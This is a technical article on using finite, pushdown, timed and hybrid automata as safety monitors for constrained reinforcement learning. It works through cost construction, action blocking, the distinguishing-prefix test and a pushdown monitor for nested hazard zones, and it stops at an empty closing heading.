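# Pushdown and hybrid automata as safety monitors in reinforcement learning

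## Background: safety constraints, monitors and constrained decision processes

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Many applications also limit what the agent may do. Some limits apply to a single moment, such as a ban on a robot arm touching a person, while others depend on what happened earlier. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar, 2022) mentions a warehouse robot that must not take two right turns in a row, because that would be a U-turn against one-way traffic, and a household scheduler that must not start the dryer before the washer.

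Judging a history requires a record of the relevant part of it. An automaton is a mathematical machine that reads a sequence of events one by one and updates its memory by a fixed rule. A constraint monitor is an automaton that reads the agent's trajectory (the sequence of states and actions) and reports any violation of the safety constraint. Most work uses finite automata, whose memory is one of a fixed number of states. Pushdown automata, which add a stack, and hybrid automata, which add real-valued variables that evolve over time, can monitor constraints that no finite automaton can.

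### Rewards, costs and limits

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of landing in s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action alone, however the agent got there. A policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. Its expected return is

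J_r(π) = E_π [ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ],

where the average runs over the trajectories that the policy and the environment produce together.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function c and a limit d. Replacing r by c in the formula above gives the expected cost J_c(π), and the problem becomes

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

With several constraints, each has its own cost function and its own limit.

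Folding safety into the reward can lead an agent to choose a risky action over a safe one. *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) gives a small example. One action is always safe and reaches the target half the time. A second action leads to an unsafe state 40% of the time but is more likely to reach the target safely. An agent that maximises the single probability of "reach the target and stay safe" therefore always takes the second action. If a separate constraint requires at least 90% of runs to stay safe, the best policy takes the risky action with probability 1/4, which uses up exactly the permitted 10% (1/4 × 0.4). This policy has to randomise, which an unconstrained MDP never requires.

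A limit on expected cost is one way to state a constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common forms. Some bound the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state, and others require the total cost to stay under the limit with probability 1. These constraints are not equivalent, but a limit on expected cost can also bound the probability of a violation. If each unsafe step costs 1 and there is no discounting, the probability of at least one unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, which is the expected cost. With a limit of 0.1, an episode therefore has at least a 90% chance of containing no violations.

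Discounting makes J_c ≤ d a weaker limit on the probability of an accident. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 200 adds about 0.13 to the discounted cost, so a policy that commits one at that step in 70% of its episodes still meets the limit of d = 0.1.

### Safety constraints as bad prefixes

The cost c(s, a) depends on a single step, but the constraint "never move left, right, left, right" concerns four. Formal verification, which proves properties of hardware and software, defines such constraints precisely. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) treats a behaviour as an infinite sequence of events and a constraint as the set of sequences it allows. A finite sequence is a bad prefix if no continuation makes it an allowed sequence. The constraint is a safety constraint if every disallowed sequence starts with a bad prefix.

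A violation of a safety constraint always happens at a definite moment, and nothing the agent does later can repair it, because every extension of a bad prefix is also bad. The violation occurs at the last event of the minimal bad prefix, the one that contains no shorter bad prefix. One of Kupferman and Vardi's examples is the requirement that every message received was previously sent, which is violated as soon as a message arrives that was not sent. "The robot eventually reaches its charger" has no bad prefixes if the robot can always still get there, so it is not a safety constraint, and no monitor could report that the robot has failed.

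A monitor's verdicts reflect this asymmetry. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a monitor returns "true", "false" or "inconclusive" after each event, and a "true" or "false" verdict never changes afterwards. For a constraint like the ban on the sequence left, right, left, right, the monitor never returns "true", because the agent could still break the rule after any history without a violation. It returns "inconclusive" until a violation occurs, and then "false".

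A monitor may also report a violation late. Kupferman and Vardi distinguish a "tight" automaton, which accepts every bad prefix, from a "fine" one, which need only accept one bad prefix of every violating sequence. For the constraint "p always holds", an automaton that waits for one more event after p fails is fine but not tight. Fine automata can be much smaller and work nearly as well for proving a system correct. The delay matters more in reinforcement learning. The agent can still learn something from a cost that arrives one step late, but a warning that late cannot stop the action that caused the violation.

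### From a trajectory to a cost

*Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) connected the two theories by building the cost function of a CMDP from a translation function, a recogniser and a cost assignment.

The translation function f turns each step of the environment into an event from a finite list. In their Atari games, f returns the agent's action unchanged. In their simulated robots, where an action is a continuous force on a joint, f maps negative forces to "left" and positive forces to "right". Their version takes the state and the action as input, and the more general form also takes the next state. Other papers, including *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), call f a labelling function. It should be chosen with care because a monitor cannot react to anything that f leaves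 out.

The recogniser is the constraint monitor itself. It starts in a state q_0, and a transition function δ moves it to a new state after each event. Reaching certain states signals a violation. The cost assignment C then turns the monitor's move into a number, in the simplest case 1 for entering a violating state and 0 otherwise. Chained together, one step looks like this:

e_t = f(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), then q_{t+1} = δ(q_t, e_t), then c_t = C(q_t, q_{t+1}).

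The cost c_t now depends on the monitor's state q_t as well as on the environment, so the environment's state s_t alone no longer satisfies the Markov assumption. The pair (s_t, q_t) does, so Quint and colleagues let the agent observe the monitor's state. The decision process over these pairs is called the product.

Their "no-dithering" constraint shows the recogniser at work. It forbids the agent to move left, right, left, right in immediate succession. A finite automaton needs four states to follow the pattern and a fifth to signal the violation:

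| State: the part of the pattern just seen | After "left" | After "right" | After any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1: left | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2: left, right | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: left, right, left | 1 | violation | 0 |

Suppose the agent moves left, left, right, left, right. The monitor starts in state 0, and the first "left" takes it to state 1. The second "left" keeps it there, because that move could be the start of the pattern. An automaton that returned to state 0 at this point would miss the violation. The next two moves lead to states 2 and 3, and the final "right" completes the pattern. The costs over the five steps are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1.

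Small choices in the table change what the constraint means. The monitor does not report the sequence left, right, pause, left, right, because a pause returns it to state 0. A designer who counts that sequence as dithering would make a pause leave the state unchanged.

In the theory of bad prefixes, nothing later in the trajectory can undo a violation, so the monitor stays in its violating state. Quint and colleagues instead reset the monitor to its initial state after each violation, so that it can catch further violations in the same episode. If the verdict is permanent and incurs a single cost of 1, the undiscounted J_c is the probability of a violation. With the reset, it is the expected number of violations, excluding those that overlap one already counted. For example, the sequence left, right, left, right, left, right counts as one violation, although the pattern is complete at both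 the fourth and the sixth move. A limit of d = 0.1 therefore bounds the probability of a violation in the first case and this expected number in the second.

### Beyond finite automata

Quint and colleagues used finite automata throughout. They remarked in one sentence that the rest of their framework "can be easily modified" to work with richer machines, and named pushdown and hybrid automata as examples.

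A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack, an unlimited memory that it can read and change only at the top. It can check that an agent closes gates in the reverse of the order in which it opened them, however many there are.

A hybrid automaton is a finite automaton with real-valued variables whose rates of change depend on the automaton's current mode. For example, it can track a motor's estimated temperature, which rises while the motor runs and falls while it rests, and report a violation when the estimate exceeds a limit.

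The substitution is easy to write down, because the framework's only major assumption about the recogniser is that it has some meaningful state for the other parts to use. In the formulas above, q_t becomes the monitor configuration, which is the finite state plus the stack contents or the values of the variables. But while the no-dithering monitor has five configurations, a monitor with a stack or a real-valued variable can have infinitely many. The agent has to learn from these configurations, and a guarantee in advance requires reasoning about all of them.

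Finite automata have remained the usual choice. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, derive their safety signal from a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that reads infinite sequences. They find the states from which no accepting state can be reached and treat any move into one as unsafe, using the same idea as a bad prefix. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) combines an MDP with two finite automata, one for each specification. Varricchione and colleagues trained agents using a machine with a stack, but it computes rewards. Such a machine can compute costs in the same way, but their results apply to constraints only by analogy because an agent does not have to keep its rewards within a limit.

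### Three jobs and two uses

Much of the relevant theory comes from verification, where "using a monitor" can mean several things. It helps to keep three jobs apart.

Running a monitor means feeding it the events of one trajectory and reading its verdicts. Bollig describes this as monitoring. It requires no model of the environment, and for the no-dithering automaton it takes one table lookup per step.

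Checking a monitor before use requires considering every trajectory the environment could produce. Kupferman and Vardi combine a model of a system with an automaton for bad prefixes and search for a path to a violation. If there is none, the system is safe. Before training, Raman and colleagues check whether the constraint can be enforced at all when some events, such as breakdowns, are outside the agent's control. They require that an uncontrollable event after an allowed history always lead to another allowed history.

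In their example, one robot delivers items to a buffer that holds one item, and a second robot empties it. The first robot must deliver each item within five steps of picking it up. It can reasonably pick one up while the buffer is full, because the second robot will normally empty the buffer in time. But if the second robot breaks down, meeting the deadline depends entirely on when it is repaired, so the constraint cannot be enforced as written. The nearest enforceable version makes the first robot wait until the buffer is empty before picking anything up. An engineer would want to know this before training starts.

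Finding a policy that satisfies the constraint is the CMDP problem. It requires optimisation and, because the transition probabilities are usually unknown, learning. A monitor can work perfectly even if no good policy exists or the training algorithm fails to find one.

A verdict has two uses. The first is to assign a cost that the agent learns to avoid, as in the formulas above. Violations can still happen, and the limit d bounds them only on average.

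The other use is to block actions. Quint and colleagues reserve this for constraints that the agent must never break. Before each action takes effect, their system tries it on a copy of the monitor. If the monitor would enter a violating state, the system moves on to the agent's next-best action. When the no-dithering monitor is in state 3, for instance, "right" is unavailable. Blocking can keep every trajectory free of violations, both during and after training, which a limit on an average cannot do.

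Blocking an action also requires knowing beforehand how it would change the monitor's state. The no-dithering monitor reads only actions, so its next state is known before the agent acts. If a monitor also reads the environment's response, blocking requires a model of that response. Looking one step ahead may not be enough, because the agent can reach a point where every remaining action leads to a violation. Quint and colleagues end the episode in that case, though it could not arise with the constraints they tested. A component that blocks or replaces actions early enough to avoid such situations is called a shield.

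## Choosing a monitor: when a finite automaton is enough

Five states are enough for the no-dithering monitor because its verdict depends only on how much of the forbidden pattern the agent has just completed, regardless of how many moves came before. Choosing a monitor for another constraint means finding out which facts about the past affect the verdict and whether a fixed number of states can record them.

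### Questions to ask about a constraint

It helps to check the environment's state first, because the translation function can read that state and the monitor does not have to record anything already in it. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019), another version of the paper that introduced the no-dithering monitor, handles distance this way. Its translation function maps the highest reading from a robot's hazard sensors to one of ten events, so the monitor never has to track the robot's position.

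If the verdict does depend on the past, four questions narrow the choice:

1. Does it depend on a count that can grow without limit? Then the monitor needs a counter. A pushdown automaton can act as one by pushing the same symbol for every unit, so that the height of the stack is the count.
2. Does it depend on the order of events that are still open, such as gates opened and not yet closed? If the agent must always close the latest one first, a stack is the right memory.
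3. Does it depend on the time since some event? A timed automaton, a finite automaton with clocks that all run at rate 1, can measure that.
4. Does it depend on a quantity that builds up at different rates in different situations, such as heat or a radiation dose? That takes a hybrid automaton.

If the answer to all four questions is no, a finite automaton is enough. It may still be enough if an answer is yes, because many constraints limit how far the monitor has to count. For example, "never have more than five gates open" depends on a count, but the agent has already broken the constraint once the count passes five. Seven states are therefore enough, one for each number from 0 to 5 and one for the violation.

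### The distinguishing-prefix test

There is an exact test for doubtful cases. Two histories are distinguishable if some continuation breaks the constraint after one but not after the other. A monitor must be in different configurations after two such histories, because from the same configuration it would give the same verdicts for every continuation. Histories that are not distinguishable from each other belong to the same group. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that a finite automaton can monitor the constraint exactly when the number of groups is finite, and that the smallest such automaton has one state per group.

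If the verdict is permanent, the no-dithering constraint divides histories into five groups, which match the five states of its monitor. For example, among histories without a violation, adding the event "right" causes a violation only in those that end in left, right, left, so these belong to a different group from the rest.

By contrast, the constraint "never release more than was acquired" divides histories into infinitely many groups. Suppose one agent has acquired three units and another has acquired five. Four releases break the constraint for the first agent but not for the second, so the two histories belong to different groups. The same argument works for any two numbers m < n, with m + 1 releases as the continuation, so every number of acquisitions has its own group.

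Every finite automaton therefore misjudges some history. If it has k states, at least two of the k + 1 histories with 0, 1, 2, …, k acquisitions must end in the same state. Suppose these two have m and n acquisitions, with m < n. After m + 1 releases, only the first has more releases than acquisitions, but the automaton gives both the same verdict, so it either misses a violation or raises a false alarm.

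*A Theory of Register Monitors* (Ferrère, Henzinger and Saraç, 2018) discusses the constraint that every grant by a server must match an earlier request. The monitor keeps one integer that goes up with each request and down with each grant, and it reports a violation if a grant arrives when the integer is zero. The paper's results concern safety monitors, so they apply directly to constraints.

A designer who caps the count at 10 can choose which kind of error the monitor makes. If the monitor ignores acquisitions beyond the tenth, an agent that acquires twelve units and releases them all triggers a false alarm at the eleventh release. If the monitor treats ten as "ten or more" and permanently stops counting, it misses every later violation. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2021) describes a similar trade-off for a monitor that measures a server's longest response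 time. With k states, the monitor can count no higher than k, so it underestimates longer responses, and each additional state lets it count one step further.

### Eight constraints and their monitors

The table assumes real-valued time and sets no limit on the length of an episode or the depth of nesting.

| Constraint | What the monitor has to record | Weakest sufficient monitor |
|---|---|---|
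| Never move left, right, left, right in a row | Progress through the pattern | Finite automaton |
| Never release more than was acquired | One unlimited count | One counter |
| Leave areas in the reverse of the order of entry | The areas still open, in order | Pushdown automaton |
| Return by retracing the outward path | The whole path | Pushdown automaton |
| Pick up the passenger within 14 minutes | Time since the start | Timed automaton with one clock |
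| Keep the total radiation dose below a limit | The dose so far | Hybrid automaton with one variable |
| Serve two kinds of request in order of arrival | The queue of waiting requests | A queue; one stack is not enough |
| Never release more than was acquired, for each of two resources | Two unlimited counts | Two counters; one stack is not enough |

Nested entry and exit is common in software. *Model-checking lock-sharing systems against regular constraints* (2022), a verification paper, calls a system nested if a process can release only the lock it acquired most recently among those it still holds. A stack directly records the order in which the held locks were acquired, but it is not always necessary. If there are four locks and a process can hold each only once, there are 65 possible sequences of held locks (1 + 4 + 12 + 24 + 24), and a finite automaton with 66 states is enough. A stack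 becomes necessary when the nesting has no maximum depth.

Recursive function calls have no maximum depth. *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (2011) gives an example in which each function must release a lock as many times as it acquires it. A single counter cannot check this. If a function acquires the lock and then calls another function that releases it, the counter returns to zero even though the inner function released a lock it never acquired. The monitor has to track acquisitions separately for each unfinished call, which a stack does by marking where each call began.

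Retracing a path uses the stack in the same way. In the maze task of Varricchione and colleagues, an agent finds a treasure and must return the way it came. They write the task as a grammar that pairs each outward move with its opposite on the way back (up with down, left with right). Their machine pushes each outward move onto the stack and, on the return, compares each move with the symbol on top. It assigns rewards, but a machine's power depends on which histories it can tell apart, whether it is used for rewards or constraints. The same memory could therefore enforce a rule that a rescue robot must leave a building by the route it has already found to be safe.

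A monitor can check a deadline with one clock and a comparison. In *About Time*, Roy, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) give a simulated taxi a reward machine whose pickup transition is available only while a clock y is at most 14. A constraint monitor would report a violation once y passes 14 without a pickup.

Clocks cannot measure total exposure. Suppose a robot may spend at most ten minutes in a contaminated room, spread over any number of visits. A clock that keeps running also counts the time outside, and resetting it at each entry erases the time from earlier visits. More clocks do not help, because each one measures the time since a single past event, while total exposure is the sum of separate visits. The monitor needs a variable that stops while the robot is outside, which makes the monitor a hybrid automaton. The variable can also grow faster in one room than in another, as a radiation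 dose would.

A finite automaton can approximate such a sum if the translation function rounds the amounts. Quint and colleagues do this for a constraint on the total force that a simulated robot applies at its joints. Rounding to the nearest tenth can add an error of up to 0.05 per step, which can build up to 5 units after 100 steps. Always rounding up avoids missed violations but can cause early alarms.

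### What a single stack cannot do

Serving requests in order of arrival requires the same information as retracing a path, but in the opposite order. Suppose requests A, B and B arrive. The stack now has a B on top, while the next request to serve is the A at the bottom. The monitor can reach the A only by popping both Bs, and with an unlimited number of requests it has nowhere else to keep what it pops. (If all requests were of one kind, no order could be wrong, and there would be nothing to check.)

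A single pushdown automaton also cannot track two independent counts. If the agent acquires three units of resource A and then four of resource B, the As lie beneath the Bs on the stack, and the monitor cannot record the release of an A without first discarding the Bs. One stack would be enough if the agent always had to release its Bs before its As. Without that rule, two one-counter monitors can run side by side, one for each resource.

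A single stack also can't check one count against two others. In *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023), an agent must collect a random amount of mail, make one coffee for each item and then deliver everything. A stack could check the coffees against the mail, but doing so would erase the record of the mail needed to check the deliveries. The paper's reward machine uses two counters.

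A machine with two counters can do things that a stack cannot, and Bester and colleagues point out that in theory it can simulate any computer program. Varricchione and colleagues accordingly rank deterministic pushdown automata above machines with one counter and below machines with two. But the simulation may take an enormous number of steps between one event and the next. When Varricchione and colleagues gave their maze task to a counter machine, it had to store the path as a number in base 4 and could only add small constants, so by step 20 recording a single move can take 4^19, or about 2.7 × 10^11, additions.

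A monitor that runs alongside a robot has to finish its work before the next event, and this changes the ranking. Ferrère and colleagues allow only a bounded number of instructions per event and prove that each additional counter then lets a monitor handle new constraints, so two are no longer enough for everything. Their proof is a numerical version of the distinguishing-prefix test. Long enough histories fall into more groups than there are configurations that a monitor with too few counters can reach. They also show that no fixed number of counters can check whether a word of arbitrary length repeats exactly, because there are 2^n words of length n over two letters, while the number of counter configurations grows only as a power of n. The same comparison rules out counters for retracing a path, so when monitors must keep up with events, a stack and a pair of counters can each check constraints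 that the other can't.

### The objection that every episode is finite

In practice, counts, stacks and episodes have limits, although everything above assumes they don't. If an episode has at most n events and there are finitely many kinds of event, there are finitely many possible histories, and a finite automaton can give the right verdict on each. The same is true if counters have a maximum, or if clocks tick in whole steps and stop mattering beyond some value. By this reasoning, every constraint in the table is finite-state, and richer monitors are unnecessary.

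Bester and colleagues rely on this fact themselves. They fix the maximum length of an episode and multiply it by the most a counter can gain in one step, which gives an upper limit for every counter. This makes the product finite, so they can use standard learning algorithms.

The objection is correct, so the question becomes how large the finite automaton would be:

| Memory | Limit | Possible contents |
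|---|---|---|
| One counter | 100 | 101 |
| Two counters | 100 each | 10,201 |
| Three clocks, whole time units | 100 each | 102^3 = 1,061,208 |
| Three clocks, tenths of a unit | 100 each | 1002^3 ≈ 1.0 × 10^9 |
| Stack with four symbols | Depth 20 | ≈ 1.5 × 10^12 |

A clock has one more value than a counter because it keeps running after 100. Roy and colleagues therefore give each clock the values 0 to M, plus one for "beyond M", where M is the largest number the machine compares a clock with. The stack figure is the number of strings of up to 20 symbols, 1 + 4 + 4^2 + … + 4^20 = (4^21 − 1)/3.

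A finite automaton is enough for the single counter, since a short program can generate its 101 states and everything known about finite automata then applies. Three integer clocks have about a million combined readings. A monitor that only has to run can still manage these, but a learner would have to handle about a million times as many states as the environment has.

Replacing the stack with a finite automaton, however, would take far more memory. On an open grid where the agent has time to go 20 moves out and 20 back, any two different outward paths are distinguishable, because the correct return from one is wrong for the other. By the distinguishing-prefix test, any finite automaton for this task needs at least 1.5 × 10^12 states. A table with one byte per state would fill about 1.5 terabytes. The stack needs only two bits per symbol, or 40 bits for 20 moves, plus a record of its height.

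Restricting time to whole steps can also change the problem. Roy and colleagues give an example in which an agent earns a return of about 11.1 by waiting a tenth of a time unit before its first move. If it can wait only for whole units, no policy earns a positive return, because every permitted wait is either too short or too long. Smaller steps solve this case but enlarge the product, and with real-valued time the product is infinite.

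### What the richer monitor buys

A more expressive monitor does not by itself make learning easier. An agent that observes the whole stack faces the same 1.5 × 10^12 possibilities whether the monitor is a pushdown automaton or an enormous finite one. In Varricchione and colleagues' single-treasure maze experiments, an agent that observed the full stack learned the task on a 5 × 5 maze but not on the 10 × 10 or 20 × 20 maze.

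The clearest advantage of a more expressive automaton is a short description that a person can check. For the mail-and-coffee task, the counter machine of Bester and colleagues has three non-terminal states: collecting mail, making coffee and delivering. An equivalent finite machine needs a separate state for each combination of task and counter values, so it grows with the maximum amount of mail. Bester and colleagues needed complex algorithms to generate these finite machines and found them hard to verify. Ease of checking matters more for a safety constraint than for a reward, because a mistake in the monitor can leave a violation unreported.

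*Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2022) proves that a decision process with recursive calls can be exponentially smaller than an equivalent one without them, even when the call depth is bounded. The proof uses a series of small decision processes, each of which calls the previous one twice and then earns a reward of 1. The nth process earns 2^n − 1 in total, so 20 short definitions describe a task with more than a million rewards. A decision process without calls needs a number of states exponential in n to do the same.

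The pushdown automaton also stays valid when the maximum path length changes, whereas a finite automaton built for paths of 20 moves gives no reliable verdict on a path of 21. Agents can also generalize to longer tasks to some extent. Varricchione and colleagues trained agents on episodes with four deliveries and tested them with eight, and those that used a hierarchical learning method eventually completed the longer task consistently.

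Finally, a learning algorithm can exploit the structure of a stack or a counter, which a numbered list of states hides. In the larger mazes, the agent that succeeded used a top-k policy, which saw only the top symbol of the stack, because that symbol alone determines the next move on the way back. The agent had less to learn because it could ignore the rest of the stack, and nobody could have identified that part of the memory in a list of 1.5 × 10^12 unrelated states.

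### The battery example

Hahn and colleagues illustrate the limits of finite reward machines with a robot that must cross a grid without draining its battery. Every action uses one unit of charge, and every time unit at a charging station adds one. They represent the charge with a recursive Markov decision process, a set of decision processes that can call one another like procedures. Charging calls a component and discharging returns from it, so the number of unfinished calls equals the charge.

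They state that no finite reward machine can express this requirement. The distinguishing-prefix test supports this, since three more moves drain a battery with three units left but not one with five, and any two charge levels can be distinguished in the same way. However, this gives infinitely many groups only if the charge can grow without limit, and their example doesn't specify a maximum charge.

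A real battery has a maximum charge. If it holds 100 units, charging it further changes nothing, so a robot that stayed at the station for an extra hour is in the same position as one that left when the battery was full. A finite automaton with 101 states, one for each charge level from 1 to 100 and one for the drained battery, therefore gives exactly the same verdicts as a counter. If the robot has a charge sensor that the translation function can read, even those states are unnecessary. A hybrid automaton is useful when there is no such sensor and the battery drains at different rates while the robot drives, lifts or waits, because the monitor then has to estimate the charge from the time spent in each mode.

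## Writing and running a pushdown monitor

Writing a monitor with a stack is much like writing the table for the no-dithering constraint, except that each entry also depends on the symbol on top of the stack and specifies how the stack changes.

### The formal definition

A pushdown monitor consists of:

- a finite set Q of states, with an initial state q_0 and a subset V of violating states
- a finite set Σ of events, which the translation function produces
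- a finite set Γ of stack symbols, including a marker ⊥ that always lies at the bottom
- a transition function δ.

The rule δ(q, e, z) = (q′, w) means that when the monitor is in state q with z on top of its stack and reads event e, it moves to state q′ and replaces z with the string w. It pushes X if w = Xz, leaves the stack unchanged if w = z, and pops z if w is empty. The monitor configuration is the pair (q, σ), where σ is the whole stack. A monitor may also have silent moves, δ(q, ε, z), which change the configuration without reading an event. Varricchione and colleagues define their reward machines in essentially the same way, except that they assign a reward to each move, whereas a constraint monitor has violating states.

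The monitor is deterministic if, for each state and top stack symbol, it has either a single silent move and no moves that read an event, or no silent move and at most one move for each event.

A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible moves, and it accepts a sequence if at least one series of choices leads to acceptance. Decker, Leucker and Thoma, in *Impartiality and Anticipation for Monitoring of Visibly Context-free Properties*, point out that a monitor must be deterministic to be implemented. The constrained decision process also needs a deterministic monitor, because the cost c_t and the next state of the product both depend on a single current configuration. A designer can make a finite automaton deterministic by tracking the set of states it could be in, but with a pushdown automaton the number of possible stacks can grow without limit, and some constraints have no deterministic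 pushdown monitor. In the maze task, finding the treasure marks the point where the agent must start to retrace its path. Without such a mark, the automaton would need a nondeterministic choice to identify when the return began.

### A monitor for nested hazard zones

Suppose a robot works in a building with two kinds of hazard zone, A and B. Zones can overlap, and the robot must leave them in reverse order of entry. There may be any number of zones of each kind, so the nesting has no maximum depth and the monitor needs a stack.

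The monitor has two states, "ok" and "violation", and the stack symbols A, B and ⊥. In the table, X stands for either A or B.

| Event in state "ok" | Top of stack | Next state | Change to the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| enter X | any | ok | push X |
| exit X | X | ok | pop |
| exit X | the other kind, or ⊥ | violation | none |
| anything else | any | ok | none |

These four rows stand for 15 transitions, one for each combination of five events and three top symbols. Once the monitor enters the state "violation", it stays there.

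The robot first enters and leaves two zones correctly. The top of the stack is on the left.

| Event | Stack afterwards | State | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | ⊥ | ok | – |
| enter A | A⊥ | ok | 0 |
| enter B | BA⊥ | ok | 0 |
| exit B | A⊥ | ok | 0 |
| exit A | ⊥ | ok | 0 |

The monitor accepts this sequence, and the empty stack shows that no zone is still open. In another episode the robot leaves A too early:

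| Event | Stack afterwards | State | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| enter A | A⊥ | ok | 0 |
| enter B | BA⊥ | ok | 0 |
| exit A | BA⊥ | violation | 1 |

The top symbol is B when "exit A" arrives, so the monitor reports a violation at once. Two counters, one for each kind of zone, would miss the violation because the robot has one A zone open.

The entry for ⊥ assumes that every episode starts outside all zones. If the robot can start inside one, the designer has to put the matching symbols on the initial stack, or the first correct exit will raise a false alarm.

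### Grammars, and what happens after a violation

A grammar can describe the same constraint in one line:

S → ε | S (enter A) S (exit A) | S (enter B) S (exit B)

Here ε is the empty sequence. Each rule pairs an entry with its exit and allows any correct sequence before and between them. Meredith (2012), in *Efficient, Expressive, and Effective Runtime Verification*, built a tool that turns such grammars into monitors for Java programs, using the methods compilers use to build parsers. The monitors report a violation when the events so far cannot begin any sequence the grammar allows. Meredith's main example is the requirement that each function release the locks it acquires. Its grammar has the same form, with functions and locks in place of the two kinds of zone.

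The tool also has a "lazy" mode, which reports the offending event and then ignores it so the monitor can find further violations. On a test program with two locking errors, the lazy monitor caught both in one run, while the ordinary version caught only the first.

Continuing after a violation is harder for a monitor with a stack than for the no-dithering monitor. After "enter A, enter B, exit A", the robot is in B alone. If the monitor resets, as the finite monitors of Quint and colleagues do, its stack is empty and it will report the robot's correct exit from B as a second violation. A lazy monitor keeps BA⊥, so it accepts the exit from B but leaves an A on the stack for a zone that the robot has already left. If the robot entered another B zone before A, its eventual exit from that zone will raise a false alarm. The correct repair would remove the A from beneath the B, but the A could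 be at any depth, and a pushdown automaton has nowhere to store an unlimited number of symbols while it pops them to reach the A. A permanent verdict avoids these miscounts but records at most one violation per episode.

### Time and memory per step

If the monitor has no silent moves, each event takes one table lookup and at most one change at the top of the stack, however tall the stack is. With two kinds of zone, each stack symbol takes one bit, so a million open zones would need about 125 kilobytes.

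Silent moves can make a single step slow. Suppose an "evacuate" event takes the robot out of every zone at once. The formal machine can pop only one symbol per move, so with 1,000 open zones it needs about 1,000 silent moves to empty its stack before it can read the next event. The average number of moves per event stays low because each symbol leaves the stack only once, but a robot with a fixed control cycle has to allow for the slowest step. An ordinary program can avoid the delay by setting its stack length to zero.

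Silent moves can also push symbols. Varricchione and colleagues show that after n events the stack holds at most nm(e + 1) symbols, where m is the most symbols one move can add and e is the largest number of silent pushing moves in a row. For 10,000 events with m = 1 and e = 2, the limit is 30,000 symbols. The formula assumes that every series of silent moves ends. A monitor stuck in an endless series of silent pushes never reads its next event, so the designer has to rule out such loops.

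Meredith tested these monitors on a standard set of Java programs, using three constraints that require unlimited memory, and judged the overhead reasonable. These were verification experiments, with no learning agent.

### Depth limits and unfinished episodes

A designer may cap the stack's depth to limit the number of configurations the agent has to learn from. With two kinds of zone and a maximum depth of 10, there are 2,047 possible stacks. The designer then also has to decide how the monitor handles an eleventh entry.

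Ignoring the entry is the worst choice, because the monitor will later compare the exit from that zone with the wrong symbol. Reporting a violation is safe, but it penalises the agent for having more than ten zones open, which the original constraint allows. The monitor can also count the extra zones without recording their kinds. It then misses exits in the wrong order while more than ten zones are open, but if the extra exits match the extra entries, the recorded part of the stack is still correct when the robot returns to depth ten. However, an agent that gains reward from leaving zones in the wrong order has a reason to go deeper than ten, where such exits are not penalised. If the limit is high enough for the longest possible episode, the monitor never needs any of these rules.

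An episode may also end while the robot is still inside a zone. The sequence "enter A, enter B" is not a bad prefix, because the robot could still leave both zones correctly. Requiring the robot to end outside all zones therefore needs a separate check on complete episodes. The translation function can produce an "end" event after the last step, and the monitor then assigns a cost if the top stack symbol is not ⊥.

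Whether that cost is fair depends on why the episode ended. A robot that declares its task finished while still inside a zone has broken the rule, but one stopped by a time limit might have been on its way out. Decker and colleagues divide the verdict "inconclusive" into "presumably true", where nothing has gone wrong so far, and "presumably false", where an obligation is still open but the system could yet fulfil it. They note that these verdicts are most useful when a system terminates. A designer can assign a smaller cost, or none, to "presumably false" when a time limit ends the episode.

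### Visibly pushdown automata

In the zone monitor, the event alone determines the stack operation. Entries push, exits pop, and all other events leave the stack unchanged. *Visibly Pushdown Languages* (Alur and Madhusudan, 2005) studies automata with this property, dividing events into calls, returns and local events. A visibly pushdown automaton pushes exactly one symbol at each call, pops one at each return, and changes only its state at a local event. It has no silent moves, and a return on an empty stack reads ⊥ without removing it. Other papers call the same model an input-driven pushdown automaton or a nested word automaton (Okhotin and Salomaa, *Complexity of Input-Driven Pushdown Automata*).

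The events alone determine the height of the stack, so all runs of a nondeterministic visibly pushdown automaton on the same events have stacks of the same height. Alur and Madhusudan use this to turn any such automaton into a deterministic one. The new automaton keeps the set of states that the old one could be in, along with a table of the state changes that the events since the last open call could have caused. At a call, it pushes both onto the stack and starts a new table. At the matching return, it pops them and combines them with the current table to get the new set of possible states. An automaton with n states may need on the order of 2^(n²) states after this conversion, or about 65,000 for n = 4. The zone monitor is already deterministic, so it needs no conversion.

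Some constraints that need a stack are not visibly pushdown. In the maze task, "up" pushes a symbol on the way out and pops one on the way back, so it is neither always a call nor always a return. The translation function can sometimes solve this by labeling events. Alur and Madhusudan prove that every constraint that a pushdown automaton can recognize becomes visibly pushdown if each event is labeled "push", "pop" or "neither". If the environment's state records whether the agent has found the treasure, the translation function can produce "up, outward" and "up, returning" as separate events, which makes the maze monitor visibly pushdown.

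### From a formula to a monitor

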